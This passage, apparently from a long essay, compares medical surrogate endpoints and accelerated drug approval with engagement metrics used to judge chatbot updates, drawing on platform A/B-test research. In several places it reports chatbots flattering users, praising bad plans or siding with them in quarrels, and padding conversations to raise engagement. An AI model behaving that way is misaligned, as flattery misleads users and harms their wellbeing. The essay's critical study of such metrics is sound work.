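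*Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research* states that a surrogate makes sense only for a specified outcome, class of intervention and population. A new mechanism therefore reopens the question of whether the surrogate holds, as happened when drug makers moved from statins to ezetimibe. For a chatbot, a new reward signal in training, such as the thumbs-up ratings in HH, counts as a new mechanism.

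This rule is harder to apply to chatbots than to drugs. Pharmacologists classify a drug by the molecule it acts on, which they often know before anyone takes it. No one has a comparable way to classify updates. Even drugs in the same class can differ, since torcetrapib and anacetrapib block the same protein but had opposite effects on heart disease. A company that repeats last month's training recipe has some reason to trust last month's evidence, but it should still compare the new model's replies with the previous model's.

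Torcetrapib improved HDL, a surrogate that no one had confirmed, but worsened blood pressure, the best-confirmed surrogate in heart medicine. Psaty and Lumley thought the rise in blood pressure alone might have justified a fuller study before approval. Likewise, when a chatbot update raises retention but does worse on a test of replies to people at risk of self-harm, the test result deserves more weight, because the link between a dangerous reply and harm to the person who reads it is much easier to defend than the link between a return visit and a better life.

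## Reviews of many trials and the rules regulators drew from them

CAST and the torcetrapib trial are famous because patients died, so they are a poor guide to how often surrogates mislead. In *Comparison of treatment effect sizes associated with surrogate and final patient relevant outcomes*, Ciani, Buyse and colleagues (2013) call complete failures of a surrogate "relatively rare". To learn how surrogates usually perform, researchers have to gather trials without choosing them for their results.

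### Larger effects in trials that use surrogates

Ciani and colleagues compared randomized trials that six leading medical journals published in 2005 and 2006. Of 511 eligible trials, 137 had a surrogate as their main outcome. The researchers matched these with similar trials that measured how patients felt, functioned or survived. After exclusions, 185 trials remained, and 134 of them reported results in the form the main analysis needed.

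Each result was expressed as an odds ratio, which is the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it. The average was 0.51 in trials with surrogates and 0.76 in trials with target outcomes. If 20% of untreated patients had a bad outcome, an odds ratio of 0.76 would reduce that to 16%, and 0.51 would reduce it to 11%. After adjustment for differences such as trial size and sponsor, the average for target outcomes was 1.46 times the average for surrogates (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 2.04). Surrogate trials also favored the new treatment more often, in 62% of trials compared with 37%.

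In 2022 Ciani and colleagues summarized this comparison as showing that surrogate trials overestimate health benefits by more than 40%. That claim is stronger than the comparison supports, because the two groups of trials tested different treatments. A drug can greatly reduce the number of people with high cholesterol but prevent a smaller share of heart attacks, and trials can measure both effects accurately. The mistake is to assume the second effect is as large as the first, as a manager would by treating a 5% gain in satisfaction as a 5% gain in wellbeing.

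The surrogate trials were also about half as large, and more of them took place at a single hospital. When the researchers adjusted for single-hospital trials as well, the ratio fell to 1.28, and the confidence interval (0.96 to 1.72) no longer ruled out equal effects.

A fairer test would follow the same drugs from their early surrogate trials to later trials of the target outcome. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials* attempted this for drugs that the FDA had approved on surrogates. The early trials again showed larger effects, but only three later trials used outcomes that matter directly to patients. Later trials also rarely tested the same treatment against the same alternative.

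### How closely surrogates track survival and health

Cancer researchers favor two surrogates for survival. Response rate is the share of patients whose tumors shrink by a set amount, and progression-free survival is the time until a tumor grows past a set threshold or the patient dies. Kemp and Prasad (2017), in *Surrogate endpoints in oncology*, argue that regulators rely on surrogates far too much. They cite a systematic review of studies that checked, across many trials, whether treatments with larger effects on a surrogate also had larger effects on survival. The review covered 65 pairings of a surrogate with survival.

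| Correlation between the two effects | Pairings |
|---|---|
| Low (0.7 or less) | 34 (52%) |
| Medium | 16 (25%) |
| High (0.85 or more) | 15 (23%) |

A correlation of 0.7 means an R² of 0.49, so the surrogate accounts for only about half of the variation in survival effects. Germany's institute for assessing treatments, IQWiG, accepts a surrogate as proven only if the whole confidence interval for the correlation is at or above 0.85. The review used only the best estimate of each correlation, so some of the 15 surrogates it counted as strong might not meet IQWiG's standard. Kemp and Prasad concede that all these cut-offs are arbitrary.

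The same kind of early measurement can track survival well in one disease and badly in another. For drugs given after colon cancer surgery, how long patients stayed free of the disease tracked survival closely across 15 trials, with an R² of 0.9. But in an analysis of 12 other trials, the disappearance of all cancer from the tissue that surgeons removed tracked survival poorly, with an R² of 0.24.

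Even the good results are based on incomplete evidence. Only five of the 36 validation studies searched for every relevant trial, published or not. They identified 684 trials with useful data but could extract it from only 352. If the missing trials differ from the available ones, the true correlations could be higher or lower.

Many surrogates for chronic diseases other than cancer have had no such check. Joshua Wallach, an epidemiologist at Emory University, led a 2024 study of 37 surrogates for 32 of these diseases. All 37 surrogates are in an FDA table of measurements that companies may use to win approval. His team looked for meta-analyses, which combine the results of several trials, and found none for 59% of the surrogates, according to MDedge's *Follow-Up Outcomes Data Often Missing for FDA Drug Approvals*.

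For the rest, the team found 54 meta-analyses covering 109 pairings of a surrogate with a health outcome. Of the 59 pairings with a published correlation or R², only ten had a strong one. The other 50 had only slopes or similar results, and about half of those included a statistically significant association. A missing meta-analysis does not prove that a surrogate is bad, since researchers may not have done one yet. But the typical meta-analysis combined about 18 trials and 90,000 patients, so no one can produce this evidence quickly when a decision is due.

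### A ladder of evidence

Specialists grade the evidence for a surrogate at three levels. The weakest is a plausible mechanism, where knowledge of the disease suggests that changing the surrogate should change the outcome. The next is an observational finding that the surrogate and the outcome are associated in individual patients. The strongest is a finding across randomized trials that treatment effects on the surrogate are associated with treatment effects on the outcome.

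Wheaton and Bujkiewicz (2025), in *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment*, used this ladder to examine decisions by NICE, which advises the health service in England and Wales on which treatments to pay for. They had documents for 47 appraisals of cancer drugs from February 2022 to May 2023. In 18, the case for the drug relied partly on surrogates, usually because too few patients had died for a trial to measure survival. These appraisals covered 37 surrogates.

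| Best support offered | Surrogates |
|---|---|
| Randomized trials (top rung) | 11 (30%) |
| Observational studies (middle rung) | 7 (19%) |
| Clinical opinion | 12 (32%) |
| None | 7 (19%) |

Clinical opinion is at best the lowest level of evidence, so for about half of the surrogates nobody offered data linking them to the outcome. The appraisals reported the strength of the link for six surrogates and predicted the size of the benefit for only two. For one of those two, earlier trials implied that a drug had to cut the rate of recurrence to 0.77 times the comparison group's rate, or lower, to predict longer survival. This cutoff is called the surrogate threshold effect. The drug under review had cut the rate to 0.57 times, well below the cutoff.

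NICE recommended 15 of the 18 drugs for routine use (83%), almost exactly the share it recommended among all the cancer drugs in the review, so relying on surrogates did not noticeably hurt a drug's chances. However, Wheaton and Bujkiewicz found surrogates by searching for the words "surrogate" and "surrogacy", which would miss any described in other terms.

European regulators have accepted similar evidence. In *The use of validated and nonvalidated surrogate endpoints*, Schuster Bruce, Brhlikova and colleagues (2019) studied 51 medicines that went through two fast routes to approval between 2011 and 2018. Surrogates alone supported 46 of them, and the researchers found no study that placed any of these surrogates at the highest level of validation. They searched only the previous ten years and only for the exact disease in question, so they may have missed older evidence.

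Schuster Bruce and colleagues also describe a ladder by Fleming and Powers that adds a condition. A surrogate counts as validated only if there is strong evidence that the treatment's other effects are acceptably safe. This condition would have excluded torcetrapib even if HDL had been a proven surrogate.

Slingshot AI's case for using next-day return as a metric belongs in the middle tier, and there is a strong case for putting accuracy on medical questions in the lowest. Moving either metric to the top tier would require A/B tests that also measure wellbeing.

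### Accelerated approval as a third choice

A regulator with promising but incomplete evidence has options besides approving a drug for good or refusing it. The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, after patients campaigned for more flexible standards. It is open to drugs for serious diseases that existing treatments do not adequately address. *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* explains that, for regular approval, the FDA is supposed to accept only surrogates already known to predict benefit. Accelerated approval requires only that the surrogate be "reasonably likely" to predict it.

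In exchange, the company must run a confirmatory trial to verify that patients benefit. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one, and if it fails, the agency can withdraw the approval. Europe's version puts more of the burden on the company. According to *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases*, a conditional authorization there lasts one year, and regulators renew it annually until the evidence is complete.

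More than 80% of accelerated approvals are for cancer drugs, but companies often avoid the scheme even for these. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that most adult cancer approvals over the past two decades were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses based on surrogate endpoints. Kemp and Prasad point out that a regular approval does not require companies to show later that the drug works.

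### What confirmatory trials found

*Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Scheffer Cliff and colleagues, 2025) traced every accelerated approval of a cancer drug from 1992 to 2022, counting each use of a drug separately. *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (American Association for Cancer Research, 2024) describes a narrower study by Cliff, Liu and Kesselheim at Harvard. They examined approvals from 2013 to 2017, all of which had allowed at least five years for a confirmatory trial, and asked whether patients had lived longer or better.

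| | Approved 1992–2022 | Approved 2013–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 167 | 46 |
| Converted to regular approval | 102 (61%) | 29 (63%) |
| Withdrawn | 31 (19%) | 10 (22%) |
| Still provisional | 34 (20%) | 7 (15%) |
| Benefit to patients demonstrated | Not assessed | 20 (43%) |

At least nine of the 29 converted approvals lacked evidence that patients lived longer or better. Many confirmatory trials had measured another surrogate instead. In the Harvard group's wider sample of 48 conversions, the FDA based 44% on progression-free survival and 40% on overall survival. Most of the others relied on tumor shrinkage, and the FDA converted one approval despite a negative trial. Cliff told AACR that once the agency converts an approval, it has much less power to demand further trials or remove the drug.

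The 43% figure may understate how many of the drugs were beneficial, because seven approvals still had trials in progress and longer follow-up may reveal benefits in others. The figure could also be too high, because the researchers relied on published results, which they warned may have made the drugs look better than they were, according to Oncology Nursing News.

Withdrawals took a median of 3.8 years in Tibau and colleagues' data. The median was also 3.8 years when the confirmatory trial was already running at approval, but 7.3 years when it was not. Only 31 approvals ended in withdrawal, so these medians are imprecise. The Harvard researchers found that withdrawal times fell from 9.9 years for approvals in 2013 to 3.6 years for those in 2017. Part of that drop may not be real, because drugs approved in 2017 had not been on sale long enough for a ten-year delay to appear.

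Some early features of a drug helped predict whether it would be withdrawn. Tibau and colleagues scored the original trials on a standard European scale of clinical benefit, and drugs with low scores had 4.6 times the odds of withdrawal. Drugs aimed at a specific genetic change in the tumor had about a quarter of the odds of other drugs. This suggests that a well-understood mechanism and a large early effect are both some evidence in a drug's favor, although a drug that escapes withdrawal has not necessarily helped anyone live longer. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, a study of the 102 conversions, found that the most beneficial drugs tended to finish their confirmatory trials soonest, and advises patients and doctors to be wary of drugs whose trials run late.

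### What US law changed in 2022 and since

Companies had little reason to finish confirmatory trials quickly, since they could sell the drug in the meantime, and the FDA's procedure for withdrawing a drug was slow. Congress changed both the incentive and the procedure in December 2022 through the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be underway before it grants accelerated approval. RAPS reports that the agency can also specify enrollment targets, an agreed protocol and a completion date.

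Companies must report progress on the trial about every 180 days, and RAPS notes that failing to pursue it diligently is itself grounds for expedited withdrawal. The FDA no longer has to wait for a trial to prove that a drug doesn't work before withdrawing its approval. Companies can still appeal, but on a shorter timetable, according to *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*. The agency described the withdrawal procedure in draft guidance in December 2024. A month later it issued *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), so that companies could not satisfy the rule with a trial they had only planned.

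It is too early to measure the law's effect. Tibau and colleagues' sample ends with drugs approved in 2022. The FDA had also begun to act more often before Congress intervened, since 24 of the 31 withdrawals took place in the five years before August 2024.

The FDA has moved toward asking for less evidence at the start for rare-disease treatments. Akin Gump's *FDA Announces Draft Guidance for Industry Regarding Accelerated Approval* mentions a separate draft from February 2026 on a "plausible mechanism" framework for individualized treatments. Jensen (2026) reports in *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* that in October the agency announced an initiative to make reviews of rare-disease drugs more flexible. When only a handful of people have a disease, nobody can run enough trials to reach the strongest level of evidence. The makers of a chatbot with hundreds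 of millions of users can't justify weaker evidence on those grounds.

### The time surrogates save

HIV drugs are the best argument for acting on a surrogate. Untreated HIV usually takes years to cause AIDS, but an effective drug lowers the amount of virus in the blood within weeks. If regulators had waited for survival data on every new drug, patients with few alternatives would have died while drugs that could have saved them were still in trials.

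Estimates of the time saved elsewhere vary widely. Schuster Bruce and colleagues cite a European Medicines Agency figure of four years on average for conditional authorization, and an American estimate that using surrogates shortens cancer drug development by 11 months. The two figures measure somewhat different things, but even 11 months is a long time for someone with advanced cancer.

Kemp and Prasad doubt that companies always use surrogates to save time. A company can use one to test its drug in patients at an earlier stage of disease, who are more numerous but whose tumors take longer to grow. Kemp and Prasad compare two breast cancer drugs. One trial measured survival in patients whose cancer had returned or resisted treatment, and the other measured progression-free survival in patients starting treatment. Both trials took roughly three and a half years to produce results, but the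 second drug had a larger initial market. A comparison of two drugs doesn't show how often companies use surrogates this way.

Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, studied 90 accelerated approvals from 2012 to 2020 and the 178,708 people on Medicare, the US health insurance program for older adults, who received the drugs while the approvals were still provisional. They estimated that these patients gained 76,164 years of life, an average of about five months each.

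Three approvals, for drugs against melanoma and lung cancer, produced 68% of the years of life gained. Fewer than half of the patients received a drug that prolongs survival, and 17% received a drug for a use that the FDA or the company later withdrew. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. These figures come from a model that extrapolates survival from trials and counts only years of life, not side effects or any improvement in how patients felt.

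A regulator who refused every drug without survival data would have prevented most of the waste but would also have lost most of the benefit. Nobody could be sure in advance which three approvals would matter, so the case for provisional approval depends on quickly finding out which of the other drugs don't work.

### Provisional release of a model update

A chatbot company could copy the central part of this scheme by releasing a promising update to most users, keeping a randomly chosen group on the old version, and surveying both groups about their wellbeing after, say, three months. It would have to set the comparison group aside before the general release, because afterwards everyone would have the update. Congress's rule about having the trial underway is therefore even more useful for software than for drugs.

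The study could be far larger than most in medicine. In Tibau and colleagues' sample, the trials behind accelerated approvals had a median of 130 patients, and two-thirds had no comparison group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one-twentieth of a standard deviation in WHO-5 scores, a company would need about 6,300 completed surveys from each group, by the usual formula. If a third of the people it invited responded, it would have to invite about 19,000 per group, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. Recruitment would be easy, but nonresponse could bias the results.

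The confirmatory study would have to measure users' wellbeing itself. If a company released an update because more users came back the next day, then confirmed it because more came back the next month, it would repeat the weakness of cancer drug approvals that were based on one surrogate and confirmed with another.

Frequent updates are a bigger obstacle, because a three-month result would often be about a model that the company had already replaced. Drug trials have a similar problem. In 62% of the conversions from accelerated to regular approval that Cliff and colleagues examined, the regular approval was for a different use, which sometimes left the original question unanswered.

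But a late result would still be useful evidence about the metric. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, advise researchers to consider collecting data on the target outcome even when a trial is too small to give a conclusive result, because the data can help validate the surrogate and reveal harms. Each survey of an A/B test would add a point to the graph that compares effects on satisfaction with effects on wellbeing. After perhaps 20 varied updates, the company would know much better which metrics it could trust.

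Withdrawal would also have to mean something different. If the company has already replaced the model, it can still remove whatever caused the harm from its training recipe, such as the thumbs-up reward in HH. Europe's annual renewal suggests a useful default, in which permission to keep using a new reward signal lapses on a fixed date unless the wellbeing results have arrived. A missed deadline would then end the signal's use without anyone having to win an argument against a popular product.

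The FDA also reserves accelerated approval for serious diseases that lack good treatments. Many model updates would fail a similar condition, because most chatbot users already have a version that works. An update that greatly reduces dangerous medical errors has a reasonable claim to early release on limited evidence, but one that makes the model friendlier has a much weaker claim, even after accounting for what users lose when a company holds back a good update.

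### Who would run the confirmatory study

The company has to take part in a randomized trial because only it can randomly assign users to model versions. Outside researchers can survey ChatGPT users, but they cannot move half of them back to last month's model. Drug companies also usually pay for their own confirmatory trials, and IMPROVE-IT produced a credible result even though Merck funded it. For drugs, however, the FDA judges the evidence and can withdraw the product, while OpenAI and Slingshot AI wrote their own release rules and interpret their own results.

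A sensible arrangement would leave random assignment to the company and the rest to an outside group that does not answer to the product's managers. The group could choose the questionnaires, publish the pass mark before the results arrive, survey the users and report what it found. CAST's safety board was a similar safeguard. Users would have to consent, since answers about depression or loneliness are sensitive and the company might use them for other purposes.

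Large customers could supply some of the missing pressure on AI companies. NICE does not license drugs, but its advice influences whether the health service pays for them, and it prefers evidence on survival and quality of life to surrogates. A school system or health service that buys chatbot access for thousands of people could ask for the results of wellbeing studies before renewing its contract. This would work best for products sold to institutions. People who use free chatbots on their own would depend on the company's own rules or on a regulator with the power to enforce them.

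## Long experiments on online platforms

Online platforms with more than ten million monthly users each run 10,000 to 100,000 or more experiments a year. Most of these experiments last two weeks or less, even though the companies care mainly about results over a quarter or a year. A few have lasted much longer, and they show how often a short test would have misled the company.

### How well two weeks predict two months

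In August 2026, *Evaluating for the long term* reported the conclusions of a day-long workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. In a typical case they discussed, a company changes the algorithm that ranks posts or search results, measures clicks, likes and return visits for seven days, and wants to know how the change will affect daily use six months later. They thought a company might face a similar problem when it adjusts a chatbot's model or system prompt.

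Most participants said effects rarely change sign between the short and long run. They suspected that the published literature overstates the danger because reversals are more interesting to write about. They also found it hard to improve on the autosurrogate, the short-run version of the metric they care about. More elaborate surrogate indices sometimes predict better, but managers stop trusting a prediction if nobody can explain why it moved.

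Netflix has published the most detailed evidence for this view. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, studied 200 tests of the company's personalization algorithms, covering 1,098 new versions. Each test ran for at least 63 days. The researchers pretended that they had only the first 14 days and predicted each user's 63-day average from them:

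predicted average = b₀ + b₁ × (day 1) + b₂ × (day 2) + … + b₁₄ × (day 14)

They estimated the weights from the same users before the test or from a similar test, then compared the two groups' average predictions. If Netflix released every version with a statistically significant gain, the 14-day prediction and the 63-day measurement would have led to the same decision about 95% of the time.

Agreement is easy when most versions make no detectable difference. Of the versions that the prediction favored, 79% were winners at 63 days, and the prediction found 65% of all the winners. Together, the three percentages imply roughly these results for every 1,000 versions:

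| | Significant gain at 63 days | No significant gain at 63 days |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction favors release** | 62 | 17 |
| **Prediction does not** | 34 | 887 |

The prediction identified two-thirds of the improvements and never favored a version that turned out to be significantly worse. That is more impressive than how often it agreed with the two-month result, since a company that never released anything would also have agreed about 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix could make up for the missed improvements by running about 53% more tests. Two-week tests leave room for up to four times as many, so the trade-off is a good one for a video service.

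The comparison makes short tests look slightly better than they are. The first 14 days supply 22% of the 63-day average, so the two results share some chance errors.

Microsoft looked for experiments in which a novelty or primacy effect had reversed the result. A novelty effect occurs when people try a new feature out of curiosity and then lose interest, and a primacy effect occurs when experienced users struggle with a change until they get used to it. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) reported finding no case where either effect turned a statistically significant result into a significant one in the opposite direction. More often, good results got better and bad ones got worse.

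The size of an effect is less stable than its sign. In one Pinterest experiment, notification badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first but only 2.5% in the long run. When the music service Pandora changed how many ads it played, the effects after a year could be more than double those at two months. Size matters whenever a manager weighs a gain against a known drawback, such as a lower score on a safety test.

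Very short tests are much less reliable. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that if a change has no effect, the effect measured after one day has a 67% chance of falling outside the range that would contain 95% of results after three weeks. After two days the chance is still 55%. In one of their graphs, a metric seems to improve steadily for four days, although both groups were using the same version. They treat a week as the minimum for a test, partly because people behave differently on different days of the week. Slingshot AI tests each new prompt for Ash for about 48 hours.

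### Experiments in which the effect reversed

Workshop participants said reversals are more common with changes to the quality or relevance of content, aggressive charging in games, and some pricing experiments. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) includes several examples involving content quality or relevance, collected at an earlier workshop with staff from seven platforms.

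| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent people only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher than in the comparison group after a year |
| Facebook switched off some content-quality rules for a random group | Views of posts rose about 0.4% in a month | Overall activity was lower after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time fell 0.5% in three weeks | Watch time recovered by three months and rose above the comparison group's |
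| A search engine gave people worse results | Visits rose for three days | Visits fell, significantly so after almost two weeks |

The quality rules that mattered most at Facebook were those against clickbait and websites that exist mainly to show ads. Anyone who judged them by a one-month test would have concluded that they reduced activity and should be dropped. Cunningham and colleagues do not say when the effect changed direction or how large the later loss without the rules was, so a two-month test like Netflix's might have missed it too.

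The search experiment is the best documented. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) reports on 2.2 million people studied for 47 days in early 2011. About half of them received results from an older, worse ranking algorithm. When people in this group searched for "yahoo email", they got Yahoo's home page, a how-to article and an encyclopedia entry before anything that looked like the email login. The paper does not name the search engine, but *Evaluating for the long term* identifies it as Bing.

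Searches immediately became less successful, as measured by whether people clicked on a result and stayed there for at least 30 seconds. People also tried more queries per session, about 2% more on the first day. The early rise in visits may have been chance, since the first few days of a test are noisy. By the end, the group with worse search results had been active on 0.3% fewer days than the other group.

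The effect was larger than that small average among people who noticed the damage. Song and colleagues looked separately at about 5,000 people who had run into one of the most badly damaged searches and found that their visits fell by about 5% in the next few days and by as much as 20% on the worst days. These people tried harder at first, with more and longer queries, then increasingly used the search engine only for easy jobs such as finding a website they already knew.

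The choice of metric mattered more in this experiment than the length of the test. A manager could have reached the right conclusion within two weeks by watching visits, but would have been wrong from the first day if they had treated more queries as an improvement.

An accident at Bing showed how wrong that conclusion could be. A bug in one experiment gave people very poor search results. The number of queries per person rose by more than 10% and revenue per person by more than 30%, and Bing's executives were using share of queries and revenue per search as long-term goals. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads now looked useful next to the results. Kohavi and colleagues explain the problem by splitting the total number of queries in a month into three parts:

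queries = users × (sessions per user) × (queries per session)

A better search engine should bring people back for more sessions but let them finish each one with fewer queries. The total number of queries can therefore rise because the product got better or because it got worse. Bing made sessions per user a key part of the measure it uses to judge experiments.

The number of messages sent to a chatbot splits in the same way, into users, conversations per user and messages per conversation. A model that keeps misunderstanding requests or ends every reply with a question will raise the number of messages per conversation. Meta's continuation metric, which records whether a user writes again within ten minutes, doesn't distinguish either model from one that people enjoy talking to.

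### Why changes in quality reverse, and whether a chatbot's manner would

Clickbait takes advantage of the fact that people decide whether to click on a headline in a second or two but form their opinion of a website over months. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, argue that a platform which recommends whatever gets the most engagement rewards creators for both good content and clickbait. Many participants at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop had found that low-quality posts got more engagement. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they didn't like them.

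A rule against such posts therefore loses clicks at once, while its benefit depends on people gradually coming to expect better of the site. A change in ranking on social media can take about a month to have even half its eventual effect on the number of daily visitors. Lost trust also returns slowly. After another bug at Bing gave people a very bad experience, their use of it had not fully recovered three months later. OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o in about a day, but users' habits may take longer to recover from a bad update.

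Some improvements in quality don't reduce engagement, even at first. Meta (2022) reports that Instagram began choosing notifications by how much each would change a person's behavior, instead of by how likely the person was to click. Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement.

Like clickbait, flattery pleases people while they are reading, and they discover the harm later, perhaps when a business plan that the chatbot praised loses money. Some users found HH's praise tiresome within days, so a longer A/B test might have shown its advantage shrinking. The gain from making replies shorter or easier to read is less likely to reverse, because users can judge most of its value immediately.

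Engagement falls only if people notice that something is wrong and blame the product. Someone looking for an email login knows within seconds whether the search has worked. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a sister, hears that the sister is to blame, and stops calling her may never connect the loss with the advice, and may well use the chatbot more. A long test of retention can therefore be expected to catch behavior that irritates people, but it may never catch harmful behavior that they enjoy.

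### How few long experiments there are, and which ones

Workshop participants could name only a handful of platforms (at least seven) that run experiments on a single feature for three months or more. They acknowledged that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects change over time. Their conclusion that reversals are rare comes partly from their own experience, and companies do not choose at random which experiments to continue.

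Teams usually stop a test early if the effect is very large in either direction, and are especially quick to stop one that looks bad. The remaining long experiments therefore provide little evidence about extreme results, or about whether changes that started badly would have turned out well. YouTube discovered the benefit of demoting tabloid-style videos only because it kept doing so despite a loss in watch time. A candidate that stands out in its A/B test, as HH did, may also fall outside the range of effects that most long experiments cover.

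Short tests also include too many heavy users, who are more likely to show up during the test period. Someone who opens a chatbot once a month could easily be missing from a seven-day test, even though they will get the update too.

Participants generally agreed that a short-term metric predicts well only among experiments of the same kind, and that autosurrogates can do badly when a company launches a new product or radically changes an old one. Netflix takes this into account when it chooses metrics. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix analysts used 123 past tests to estimate how much each possible release rule would have improved the company's main goal. They picked only tests that resembled the ones they expected to run, mostly attempts to raise engagement through changes such as better recommendations. The company adopted the winning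 metric and has since computed it for 257 tests.

Less selective methods call for caution. In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) examined 196 long experiments at the delivery company DoorDash and found evidence against both of the main assumptions behind the surrogate index. One reason such assumptions fail is that people in many experiments, like users of an updated chatbot, keep using the changed product after the short test ends, so the effect keeps developing.

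Hartog and colleagues propose predicting a new test's effect on day 55 from past experiments whose effects followed a similar course over the first 20 days. A chatbot company could do the same once it had run enough long experiments. If it matched tests only on engagement, however, it could not tell whether an effect came from more accurate answers or more flattering ones.

A team can also make a good metric misleading by optimizing for it. One workshop participant imagined a company that finds a link between engagement on day 7 and engagement on day 60. If a team then sends everyone a notification every seven days, people will return on day 7 but have no new reason to return on day 60. Staff have a motive to do this because, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, platforms often tie employees' performance measures and incentives to engagement. A chatbot could similarly end each conversation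 with a promise to check in tomorrow. That might help a person in treatment for depression, but it would raise next-day return whether or not it helped.

### From engagement to wellbeing

All these comparisons, including the reassuring ones from Netflix and Microsoft, test whether a short-term business metric predicts a long-term one. Netflix can be fairly confident that a gain in the first two weeks will last two months. But if using a product more is bad for people, a lasting gain in use is worse for them than a brief one. The reversals in the table are also reversals in use. Facebook's quality rules turned out to be good for Facebook, but the experiment did not measure whether they were good for its users.

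Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that companies can't assume people come back to what is good for them. Many people seem to regret the time they spend on platforms, and the usual explanation is that companies put profit ahead of users' happiness. Kleinberg and colleagues think there is a more basic problem. Platforms learn what people want by watching what they do, but people's preferences are inconsistent, so even a company that wanted only to make its users happy could be misled by their behavior.

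Social media companies have tested part of this by changing how they order posts. Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement* reports that feeds ranked by predicted engagement consistently keep more people coming back in the long run than chronological feeds. In experiments in 2020, people switched to a mostly chronological feed spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. In an internal document published by Gizmodo, a Facebook employee accepted that ranking increases use but argued that it makes people's overall experience worse.

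Chronological feeds have problems too. In the 2020 experiments, they contained a larger share of posts from untrustworthy sources than the ranked feeds did (70% larger on Facebook), probably because the ranked feeds also applied quality rules. Jonathan Stray, a co-author of both workshop papers, said in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* that ranking by engagement is not universally bad for users.

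Researchers can also ask people what they want to see. In a 2022 experiment by Smitha Milli and others, which Cunningham and colleagues summarize, Twitter users said whether they wanted the types of posts that appeared in their own engagement-ranked timelines. Their answers were 0.18 standard deviations lower for political posts. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* argues that platforms should balance engagement against such stated preferences, and notes that the companies ran most of the few randomized experiments on ranking. Stated preferences are probably a better guide than clicks, but surveys will also favor flattery when people like being flattered.

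A few experiments measured wellbeing itself. In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favor "meaningful social interactions", such as exchanges between friends. It surveyed 100,000 people, some of whom had gone without the recent changes for six months, and found no difference in general wellbeing between them and the rest. When Instagram tried hiding the number of likes on posts, reports of feeling worse after comparing oneself with others fell by 2%, but general wellbeing did not change. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that changes in ranking typically shift broad outcomes, such as wellbeing and political polarization, by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months.

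If most changes to a product barely affect the average user's wellbeing, a company that relies on engagement to decide on routine updates will rarely do the average user much harm. It could also spend a lot on wellbeing surveys and usually learn nothing it could act on. Facebook found its measures of users' sentiment "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

The null results do not rule out harm. Detecting an average effect of 0.01 standard deviations would take about 157,000 completed surveys in each group. Effects that small could add up across many updates over a year or two without any single test revealing them. A small average effect can also hide serious harm to a few people. Cunningham and colleagues mention diet videos, which may be fine for most people but disproportionately affect someone with an eating disorder.

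Chatbot updates might also have larger effects than changes in ranking. A ranking algorithm rearranges what other people have posted, while a new chatbot model changes the text itself, including any personal advice. On the other hand, most people use chatbots mainly for practical tasks, where a change of tone may hardly matter.

Platforms have had more success with narrower questions. One company told Cunningham and colleagues that it could reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers, but found it quite difficult to improve general wellbeing. Meta regularly surveyed people about specific experiences in the past seven days, including bullying and misinformation. Instagram used such a survey to show that recent changes had made bullying less severe, though no less common. A chatbot company could ask whether people had canceled plans to keep talking to the chatbot, or had acted on its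 advice and regretted it. The answers would still be proxies for wellbeing, and they would miss harm that people do not recognize. But changes in them would be easier to detect than changes in a general wellbeing score, and much easier to interpret than changes in how often people return.

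## Randomized trials of chatbot users

Researchers at universities, AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute have begun to run the kind of experiment needed for release decisions. They randomly assign people to chat with different chatbots for days or weeks, and measure both users' wellbeing and how much they like the chatbot. These trials are the most direct test of whether the chatbots people prefer are also better for them.

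### A month with warmer and colder models

The largest of the trials compared warm, relationship-seeking models with relationship-avoiding ones (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). The relationship-seeking models joke, claim to have feelings and experiences, and show a personal interest in the user, while the relationship-avoiding models are formal and impersonal.

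The team wanted to vary this trait while changing as little else as possible. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the words as long lists of numbers. Kirk and colleagues found a list, v, that they could add at one layer of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta:

steered numbers = original numbers + λ × v

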